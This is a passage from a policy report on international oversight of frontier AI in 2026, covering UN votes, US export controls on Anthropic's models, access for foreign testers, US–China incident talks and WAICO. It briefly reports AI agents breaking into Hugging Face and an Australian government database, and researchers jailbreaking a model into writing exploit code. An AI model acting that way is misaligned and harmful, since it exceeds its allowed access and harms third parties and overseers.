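The Chinese text that comes closest to proposing verification is a July 2026 position paper. China submitted it to the first meeting of the UN's Global Mechanism on information and communications technology, a permanent forum on cybersecurity. The paper calls for "a global testing and evaluation standard and system" for the cybersecurity risk of large AI models, according to Global Times' *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026).

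A shared testing standard would help governments understand each other's results. Testers in Beijing and London, for example, would give a model the same tasks and score the answers the same way. At present, a government that hears of a "high" cyber risk abroad may not know what "high" means there.

A standard sets out how to test a model but does not entitle anyone to receive it. The word "system" might mean an international tester, or only a set of agreed ratings that each government applies to its own companies. Global Times does not report who would run the tests, whether they would cover unreleased models or who would see the results. The same paper insists on digital sovereignty and each country's right to choose its own path in AI, which suggests the second meaning.

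China made a similar offer in Geneva during the week of the Global Dialogue. Tanner and colleagues report that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, invited organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and evaluation capabilities. Pooled benchmarks can improve everyone's tests of released models. The academy did not add any Chinese models to the pool, according to Tanner and colleagues.

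None of these statements, as reported, proposes that an international body inspect a laboratory or data centre, or check what a developer has declared. This omission is only moderately informative, because no UN body had the power to request either, and diplomats don't usually refuse what nobody has formally asked for. China already checks its own developers' models under domestic rules, so it can hardly object to examination as such. It is unclear whether it would accept a foreign examiner.

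In late November, Fu Cong warned in the Council against stretching the concept of national security too far, according to elbalad.news' *الصين*. He was complaining about technological barriers, presumably including American export controls. But national security is also the most likely ground on which Beijing would refuse an inspector, so other governments could quote his warning back to him if the question of inspections arises.

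### Russia's position

Russia holds that AI should be controlled at national level, and that international talks should be intergovernmental and proceed by consensus. Each of these positions limits what a UN body could learn. National controls leave the examination of AI to each government. Intergovernmental talks give a marginal role to companies and researchers, who hold most of the information. A consensus rule lets any single state block a proposal for access. Vladimir Putin took the same general approach at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, where he offered foreign partners cooperation on AI on the basis of national sovereignty and data protection, according to Life.ru's *Россия добилась одобрения проекта резолюции по ИИ в комитете Генассамблеи ООН*.

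Russia has fewer commercial secrets to protect than the United States or China because its companies are not among the leading developers of frontier models. It is more guarded about its armed forces. In late 2025 the General Assembly voted on a resolution about military AI that did little more than convene informal exchanges in Geneva. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with Russia and the United States opposed, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Both countries also opposed a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, as did Britain and France. China did not vote against either resolution.

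Russia and the United States therefore hold opposite views of the UN's civilian work on AI but similar views of its military work. This helps explain Russia's support for the Panel and the Dialogue, since the founding resolution keeps both out of military matters.

### The vote on the Russian draft

In November 2026 Russia brought its own AI resolution to the General Assembly's Second Committee, where every member state has a vote on economic and development questions. The resolution's title referred to support for the functioning of the Panel and the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), relaying a statement by the Russian mission to the UN.

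Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a Russian state media report, says the 13-point draft would have the Assembly affirm the UN's central role in discussing non-military AI and call for respect for human rights throughout the life of AI systems. The Assembly would also oppose the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and corporations and call for wider use of the technology by developing countries. Life.ru also reports passages on the digital divide and on linguistic and cultural diversity. No published summary mentions a power to request data, test a model or visit a site.

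The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. China, India and Brazil voted in favour, and the United States, Britain and the European Union opposed it. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which summarises a UN press release.

The Russian mission dates the vote to 24 November, while EconoTimes dates it to the 25th, the date of the press release. The mission is almost certainly right, because Sputnik published its report shortly before midnight in New York on the 24th. The number of abstentions is unsettled, with the mission counting 42 and EconoTimes giving 47. EconoTimes also gives 47 for a trade resolution that the committee approved at the same meeting, so it may have copied one figure into the wrong place. However, the Russian reports all rely on the mission, so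 they don't independently confirm its count. The discrepancy does not affect the outcome, since UN committees count only votes for and against.

Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, said that most delegations did not believe the arguments of countries that were trying to delay important decisions. But the text received 79 votes, about 44% of the delegations that took part if 42 abstained and about 43% if 47 did, so more delegations declined to support it than supported it. The Panel's members had received 117 votes in February, with only two against.

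The vote was also unusually close for the day. The committee approved the trade text by 134 votes to three and a text on sand and dust storms by 179 to three, with the United States opposing both.

Chumakov told Sputnik that the supporters wanted to build their digital future without a handful of states and corporations dictating to them. He said that Russia had kept the text free of politics and that Western governments were stalling, especially on sharing technology and development aid. In the committee, Russia denied that its draft duplicated existing processes.

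The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others, a narrower complaint than the one it had made in February about sovereignty and the UN's competence. Britain said the vote itself showed that the text lacked consensus. Ireland, on behalf of the European Union, argued that Russia's text went back on something states had already agreed and would steer a different UN process on digital policy before governments had begun to discuss the substance. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

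Some other states also had reservations. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. The resolution's declared purpose was to support the Dialogue and help poorer countries, but EconoTimes reports that Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for developing countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

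The committee's approval is not final, because the Assembly's plenary is due to consider the draft in December 2026. The same 193 states vote there, so the draft should pass unless a fair number of them change their votes or too many of Russia's supporters are absent.

### Why a European "no" is not a vote against oversight

Votes on the draft are a misleading measure of countries' support for UN work on AI. By that measure, the European Union would count as an opponent alongside the United States, and North Korea as a supporter. The simplest reason the measure fails is that the draft contained no oversight for a delegation to vote against. By every published account, states that supported it would have been no more open to examination afterwards than states that opposed it.

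By contrast, Denmark, speaking for the European Union in August 2025, welcomed the creation of the Panel and the Dialogue and said that the Union had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first. EEAS's *EU Statement -- Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) shows that in May 2026 the Union was sending the organisers its views on what the Geneva meeting should discuss. In Geneva, the Union's representative, Roberto Viola, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. Switzerland, which hosted the Dialogue, joined the European statement welcoming the Panel in February, as did Norway, Canada and Australia. All four opposed the Russian draft nine months later.

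Ireland's procedural objection also had some substance. The Dialogue is mandated to meet only once more, in May 2027, alongside the review of the Global Digital Compact, which is probably the review Ireland was referring to. A resolution passed a few months before the review could give Russia and its co-sponsors a head start in deciding what the Dialogue should become. A government that wants a stronger, more independent Panel has good reason to keep that negotiation open.

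Russia's sponsorship of the text must have mattered as well. European governments have little wish to give Russia a diplomatic success during its war against Ukraine, and they may have voted against a text that they would have negotiated if Mexico had proposed it. This is a guess, because they did not give this reason in the committee. If it is correct, they had another motive unrelated to whether outsiders should examine frontier models.

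A government could have voted for the draft because it wanted technology, disliked American dominance or wished to please Russia or China. The 79 votes in favour are therefore not evidence that India or China would let a UN expert test an unreleased model.

### Sincere support or cheap influence

China's conduct could mean that it really wants the UN to govern AI, or that it wants the standing that comes with defending the UN and has found a way to get it while giving up almost nothing.

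A fair amount of evidence supports the first reading. China has held much the same position for several years and across different forums. It warned the Security Council in 2023 that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and its diplomats have since put considerable effort into resolutions, briefings and position papers. A government worried about criminals and terrorists using AI has its own reasons to want international rules. China also did not join Russia and the United States in voting against the two military texts, though those texts required little of it.

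The first evidence for the second reading is that China asks for a global framework but has not publicly specified anything that its own companies would have to disclose under it. China is also building its own organisation, WAICO, alongside the UN. In July Fu Cong briefed representatives of more than 70 countries and organisations in New York on the results of the Shanghai conference. He presented WAICO and support for the UN process as parts of a single Chinese vision, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай проведе брифинг в ООН по Световната конференция за ИИ* (2026). Tanner and colleagues think China aims to build an alternative institutional structure.

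The two motives can coexist. Most states that promote an international institution expect to gain influence from it, which doesn't prove that they are lying about its purpose. The speeches and votes don't distinguish the motives, because a sincere government and an opportunistic one would both have voted for the Panel and praised the main channel.

Only conduct that requires China to give something up would show whether its support is sincere. If the Panel asked developers in China and the United States for unpublished safety tests, and Chinese companies answered with their government's permission, that would be strong evidence of sincerity, particularly if American companies had refused. China's reaction to a Panel finding that a popular Chinese model was dangerous would also be informative, as would its choice of whether to send money and engineers to the Panel's small secretariat or to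 Shanghai.

A refusal would be harder to interpret. It would show the limits of China's support but would not prove that support insincere, because a government may want common rules and still keep foreigners away from its most valuable models.

The evidence so far fits slightly better with the explanation that China supports the forum because doing so requires little of it. This is mainly because China has rarely had to give anything up for its position and has not created occasions to do so. At the 2027 reviews, a proposal merely to extend the Panel and the Dialogue would again require no concession from China. But if another state proposed letting the Panel request test results from developers, China would have to decide whether the rule should apply to DeepSeek.

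## National control over who may examine a model

Even if the General Assembly let the UN Panel ask developers for unpublished test results, a government could stop its own developers from answering. Export controls can make it illegal to show a model to foreigners without a licence. Secrecy law can cover test results, particularly when the government ran the tests itself. Agencies can make contracts depend on how a company shares its models. Officials can also privately ask a company not to share its models or results, and a company that needs the government's goodwill will often agree. The United States relied heavily on export controls and private requests in 2026, but there is less evidence on secrecy law and contracts.

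### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it.

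Three days later, the company received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model. The order applied to users abroad, foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers, including Americans.

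Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, sends privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence. This was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. According to S&P Global (2026), bureau head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that such letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The government could therefore cut off foreign access to a model in an afternoon without publishing a rule.

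Anthropic says the order was triggered by a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to other models, and all of them completed it, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and Anthropic's own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. Kessler told the committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Outsiders cannot judge between the two accounts without seeing that evaluation.

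Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the ban also hit cyber defenders from international partners. Britain spent the weekend lobbying for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. It is unclear whether the institute kept any separate access during the suspension, but the letter made no exception for allied governments or their testers.

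The restriction would also have applied to an international body, because the Export Administration Regulations, on which the letter relied, define "foreign person" to include international organisations as well as foreign governments. Most of the UN Panel's 40 members could have queried Fable 5 from a laptop on 11 June, but by 13 June they would have needed an American licence to do so.

Lutnick restored access in stages. On 26 June he allowed access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to a second letter quoted by Fortune (2026). These were US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, writing that Anthropic no longer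 needed a licence to export them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

Glasswing's foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government over their access, even though the licence requirement had ended. The company evidently did not feel free to choose its foreign partners alone.

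Lutnick tied the withdrawal to undertakings by Anthropic, including one to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a letter that Reuters saw and the German broadcaster DW described. Anthropic published four commitments of its own. It would give designated officials earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help with the tests. It would notify the government of serious jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing safeguards. It would set aside computing power for joint research, and it would work towards a voluntary industry standard. The commitments all give the US government more insight into Anthropic's models without promising anything to foreign testers, though the company hoped the arrangement might become a template for global coordination.

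### An uncertain legal basis

Mayer Brown identifies two grounds for the June letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau demand a licence where an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation is an odd basis for a ban on all foreigners because it covers only a few countries.

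It is also doubtful that anyone had exported anything. A user of Fable 5 types a prompt and Anthropic's servers return an answer, so the user never sees the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model's technology. The bureau had concluded in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software did not count as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power.

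The regulations don't treat showing compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code. The government could argue that access to a model may give away some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can send it enormous numbers of questions and train a rival model on the answers, a practice called distillation. But it is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should matter more for a model than for compiled software.

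Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the letter. Lutnick withdrew it a week later, so a court may never settle the question.

This uncertainty does little to help an international examiner. The doubts mostly concern answers sent over the internet. Handing weights to a foreigner probably does count as a release, because the weights are the technology itself. The government therefore has a stronger legal case the deeper the access an examiner wants. In any case, a company that receives such a letter will generally comply before deciding whether to challenge it in court.

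### Requests without an order

The government has also controlled access through requests. In June, it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, the first time it had asked an American company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and from Kratsios's science office. In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the lists of partners who could use their cyber models. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

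After the June suspension, few companies would treat a White House request as optional, though the word "voluntary" may be accurate in a narrow sense. When a congressman asked what would make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

National control affected foreign testers on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK institute. This was reportedly the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported fears of a growing "protectionist" trend. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold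 new AI models*. The EU's cybersecurity agency did not have it either.

Later that month Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the UK institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request, so American developers may again share models with the institute before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted the reversal as a sign of a softer stance on international safety work.

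While the request stood, a senior US official defended it to Politico by saying "they're American companies". He added that reviewing models first had been the policy for every new frontier model, as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Yet the UK institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month. Both can be true if American testers had finished with Astra first, in which case the policy set the order of testing and Britain could examine a model once Washington was satisfied. That is far better for a foreign tester than exclusion, though the second tester may have little time with a model before its release.

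Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute was more pessimistic. He wrote that any British strategy that relied on Britain's own institute beyond the next two years was "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quoted him before the October reversal, which somewhat weakens his argument. But the reversal also partly supports it, since it shows that even a close ally's access depends on a decision in Washington. If a well-funded British institute with years of working relationships can lose access this easily, a UN body starting from nothing should expect less.

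Government purchasing is another possible source of pressure. In May the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies work around a designation that hindered their use of Anthropic's new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A government that can shut a supplier out and then let it back in is well placed to attach conditions. But by August the administration had not publicly confirmed any conditions on federal funding or procurement, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

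### The testing centre and the White House accord

The US testing institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in June 2025. It made its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. Olson (2026) noted in an opinion column, *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills*, that Microsoft, Alphabet and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give US officials early access to new models. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that NIST, the centre's parent agency, announced a multi-agency task force to evaluate models before release, a sharp change from the earlier hands-off policy.

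The centre's access depends on these agreements. Trump's executive order of 2 June kept the system voluntary. It asks developers to let the government measure their models' cyber capabilities and to provide up to 30 days of access before release if a model crosses a threshold yet to be set, according to CPO Magazine's *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access and Assessment*. Kessler's bureau, in the same department, has the power to compel. He told Congress that the centre assesses the models. At the time, his office was asking to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

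This arrangement can be awkward for both sides. Anthropic reported that the centre's researchers had tested both the original and improved safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The department had nonetheless suspended the model over fears that someone could bypass the safeguards. A developer that invites the centre in must now consider that the centre's findings could lead to an export order. That gives developers a reason to cooperate with the government, and perhaps to be careful about what they volunteer.

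On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. A competent auditor could see far more of a company than the UN Panel can, but auditors ordinarily report to the client that hires them. None of the reported terms gives a foreign or international body a right to see the findings, so the Panel would learn of them only if the companies or the White House published them.

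Incident reporting also matters, because nobody can investigate an event they have not heard about. Anthropic has promised to tell officials about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, but that promise covers only one company. Neither the June order nor the accord, as reported, imposes a federal duty to report incidents. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office, but that requirement may not last, because Trump signed an order in December 2025 to curb the states' power to regulate AI.

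### What Washington could pass on

If the US government decided to help the UN Panel, it could share its testing methods immediately, as it already does with other countries' institutes. Sharing test results would be harder, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' confidential information without legal authority. The government would therefore usually need the developer's consent.

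Some of the results may be classified as well. The White House's August framework puts the cybersecurity review of frontier models under secrecy rules. Officials could declassify a summary, such as a statement that a model can find unknown software flaws without help, but they would be unlikely to release the evidence behind it to the Panel, which has Chinese and Russian members. The Panel would then have to take the finding on trust or leave it out of its report.

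The US government may not have copies of the models to share. Anthropic promised officials early access and help with testing, which it can provide while keeping the weights on its own machines. In that case, an American official who wanted an international expert to test a model would have to persuade the developer to give that expert an account.

Permission to examine a model is probably the most useful thing the US government could give an international body. It could issue a licence or state that it has no objection to a particular test. It gave this kind of permission in October, when it reversed its position on British testing, and it did not have to release any documents to do so. After the events of June, a company would presumably want such an assurance in writing.

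### Chinese control over models and testers

Chinese regulators have stronger powers over public AI services than the American centre has. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, issued in 2023 by the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies, require a company whose service could sway public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. If inspectors ask, the company must explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled the data and how the algorithm works. The UN Panel cannot demand this much from anyone. But the measures also require inspectors to protect state and commercial secrets, and they exclude models that a company has not offered to the public in mainland China.

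The results might disappoint an international examiner anyway. Much of the testing concerns what a chatbot writes, above all on political subjects, so a model can pass and still be capable of helping with a cyberattack. The AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, covers a broader range of risks. Its first two versions, from 2024 and 2025, were guidance for developers and users and did not give outsiders a right to examine a model.

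China has no central testing institute comparable to the American or British one. The Cyberspace Administration oversees public services, the industry ministry oversees the academy that in July invited foreign organisations to pool their benchmarks, and the science ministry and the police have their own responsibilities. Several universities and research institutes formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025 to deal with foreign counterparts, but it is a network, not a regulator. A foreign examiner would have to work out whose consent was enough, and one cautious agency might be able to hold up the rest.

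Beijing can also use export law. It keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export freely, and in 2020 it added recommendation algorithms while Washington was pressing for a sale of TikTok's American business. Companies also need the Cyberspace Administration's approval to send "important data" abroad, a category that could include training records or logs. The same agency would then be the main domestic examiner and also decide what a foreign examiner may receive.

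China has reportedly considered restricting exports of its advanced models. Internal discussions are weak evidence of what a government will do, and the effect of any restriction would depend much on its wording. Developers could still publish weaker models if the rule only limited sales of the most capable ones to foreign customers. A limit on publishing weights would be far more serious, because outsiders learn much of what they know about Chinese models by studying the weights.

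### What open weights reveal and leave hidden

The June suspension worked because people used Fable 5 through servers that Anthropic could switch off. Nobody could cut off access this way if the weights had been published. American export rules also exempt software that its developer has made widely available, so publishing weights weakens legal control as well as practical control.

American testers did not need Beijing's permission to examine DeepSeek's models, because DeepSeek publishes its weights. Senator Ted Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, cited a September 2025 evaluation in which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found shortcomings and risks in those models.

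Testers who have the weights can train away a model's refusals and keep their test questions secret from the developer. But without the training data, they may be unable to prove that a suspiciously good score came from memorised answers. They also lack the developer's safety tests, logs of what went wrong in training and records of how its staff use the model. The service that customers use may have extra filters or instructions, so even a thorough test of the weights can be misleading about how the service behaves.

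Outside examiners also cannot test models that a developer withholds or uses only internally. Anyone who tested Fable 5 in July was testing the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but Fable 5's safeguards would have hidden much of what made Mythos 5 dangerous.

Governments cannot recall published weights, but they can discourage a company from publishing the next set. They have more reason to do so as models become more capable, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Governments therefore have the most reason to oppose publishing the models that outside examiners most need to see. If a Chinese laboratory built a model as good at cyberattacks as Mythos 5, Beijing might be as reluctant as Washington to let the laboratory publish the weights.

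## US–China talks and smaller coalitions

A government that controls who may examine its models can also choose where to discuss them. In a universal body such as the UN General Assembly, it has one vote among 193 and cannot exclude rivals or critics. In a bilateral channel or a coalition it forms, it picks the participants, shapes the agenda and decides what to publish. It can move a question out of the universal body without a veto, by continuing to send a delegate there while its senior officials negotiate elsewhere.

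The United States came close to this pattern in one week of September 2026. On Sunday the 20th, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spent hours in talks with China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, that included AI. On Tuesday and Wednesday, Trump and Kratsios told the UN that the United States rejected international control of AI. By Saturday the 26th, the United States and China had agreed to set up a bilateral channel on AI. The UN had no access before these events, so they did not reduce it.

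### From the Beijing summit to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume official talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The Biden administration had tried such a dialogue once. Ryan Hass, a former White House official on China, called it "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) because the two delegations arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the results. He advised both governments to agree on the agenda and expected results before meeting again. He thought AI-assisted cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure were the most pressing topics.

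Bessent and He held preparatory talks in New York four days before Xi's visit to Washington began. Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for national security incidents and a shared view of common goals and threats, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*, and he called for more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said American export controls were not on the agenda in the AI discussions.

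Leaving out export controls and trade blacklists narrowed the talks considerably. These restrictions were the main grievance of the Chinese contacts whom Graylin, Triolo and colleagues met at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). Their most frequent request was for Washington to take Chinese firms off the blacklists. Several also argued that American limits on computing power leave Chinese laboratories with less of it for safety tests. Washington has reason to discount this argument, since accepting it would also get China more chips, but a laboratory short of chips would plausibly cut safety tests before it cut training.

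On the Monday, Bessent said the two sides had "formalized" the dialogue and would meet again in Shenzhen in two months. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reported that the next step would be to define shared protocols for critical threats. Bessent mentioned uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors.

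The leaders endorsed the plan that week. On 26 September, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI to be held in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The same day, Trump told reporters that he meant to share little. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, and he put the American lead over China at a year or more.

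Bessent described a somewhat broader exchange in a November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit. He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in control of the technology, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also said they were setting up a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident.

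The channel was not yet working when the leaders gathered for the Asia-Pacific summit. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cited a Reuters report that communication still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told the media that he and Xi had discussed AI. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) found few concrete gains for the United States in the public announcements. There is no clear public sign that the AI dialogue itself met in Shenzhen, that the channel opened or that anyone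 exchanged a testing method.

Vladimir Putin joined the two presidents there for the first summit of all three countries. In a joint declaration, the three leaders addressed nuclear risks, energy supplies and UN reform, and told the International Criminal Court to respect the limits of its authority, according to Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026). Sputnik's summary does not mention AI, and Russia is not known to take part in the US–China channel. Analysts found the declaration vague, but the three powers could evidently agree in public that an international court should stay within its authority.

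### What each side would tell the other

The public accounts do not define an incident. Bessent spoke of national security incidents in September and serious incidents in November, and both phrases let each government decide for itself what counts. His examples of critical threats better indicate what he meant, but they were topics for later protocols, not agreed categories.

Three cases show how much depends on the definition of an incident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and since Bessent listed uncontrollable agents as a threat, an attack like that would presumably count. But the companies disclosed it themselves, so a call to Beijing would have added something only if it had come earlier or contained more detail. In the second case, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database. Australia was a third country, so a bilateral channel would not entitle it to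 a warning. The third case is hypothetical. If a laboratory found in testing that an unreleased model could help design a pathogen, no harm would have occurred yet, and a government could easily decide that there was no incident to report. Governments would be least willing to send this kind of notice, though an outside assessor would learn the most from it.

The contents of a notice are just as unsettled. To contain an escaped agent, the other side would need to know quickly which systems the agent had attacked, how to recognise its traffic and whether the developer could still shut it down. It would not need the model's weights or training details. A useful warning can therefore reveal very little about the model, which makes the channel easier to accept for a president who does not want to "open it up".

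Nobody has reported any means of verification. If Washington told Beijing that an American company had shut down its rogue agents, Chinese officials could watch their own networks for further attacks but would have to trust Washington about the rest. Silence would be even harder to interpret, because it could mean that nothing had happened, that a government had hidden something, or that a company had not told its government. The last is a real possibility in the United States, where developers have no general federal duty to report incidents.

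Exchanging best practices for testing would reveal a little more. Each government would learn which dangers the other worries about and perhaps how it looks for them, but it would learn nothing about a particular model until someone ran the test and shared the result. In his reported remarks, Bessent did not promise to share test results or provide access to models.

The two governments' accounts agree on the incident channel and the November dialogue, but the American account is otherwise more detailed. AP's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* described China's September statement as a single page, light on details. The White House said the leaders had also agreed on the term "super intelligence", but Chinese officials were still speaking of artificial intelligence in November. The reported Chinese accounts contain nothing matching Bessent's exchange on pre-release testing,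 though Xi and Bessent used similar language about human control.

This may only reflect diplomatic habit, since Beijing often publishes less than Washington, and Chinese officials may have agreed in private to everything Bessent described. But Hass blamed mismatched expectations for the failure of the Biden-era talks, and the published record is consistent with the same problem now. If American officials arrive with test protocols and Chinese officials arrive to discuss principles and export controls, the next meeting may not go much better than those talks did.

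### WAICO

China has meanwhile built an organisation that it can lead without the United States. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The organisation aims to promote cooperation and global governance on AI and to steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

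Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos were among the founders, according to the ministry. Graylin and colleagues add Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, and note that no major Western democracy signed. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 37, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). They were Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

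The ministry's summary of the agreement does not mention a council, voting rules, a budget or a power to test models. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open source. None of these requires anyone to open a model to inspection. The full agreement may contain more, but if China had created the first intergovernmental right to examine AI models, it would probably have said so in its announcement.

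Common standards could still produce some information. If several dozen governments adopted the same safety test and refused to buy models without a result, Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to run the test and publish the score. The score would be the developer's own evidence about a product on sale, which is near the bottom of the ladder of access. Its value would also depend on what the test measured. China's domestic tests mostly concern what a chatbot writes, and a WAICO test modelled on them could miss more serious dangers.

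WAICO membership may not even guarantee the use of China's best models. Beijing has reportedly considered export restrictions, which would apply to WAICO's other members unless Beijing exempted them. But laboratory leaders in Shanghai told Graylin and colleagues that they had felt no government pressure to close their models.

WAICO's relationship to the UN is ambiguous. Tanner and colleagues report that some AI policy specialists at a closed meeting in July described WAICO as more for show than a source of clear commitments. Yet Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative on AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He added that a handful of countries or companies could not govern the technology. Xi announced 5,000 training places over five years for people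 from developing countries, which fits the UN's own plans for capacity-building.

Graylin and colleagues think WAICO is intended to compete with the UN but in substance complements it. They recommend that Western governments seek observer status and take part in WAICO's technical work on evaluation. That seems sensible and easy to try. Observers could find out whether WAICO intends to test anything, which is unclear from its founding announcements.

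### Pax Silica

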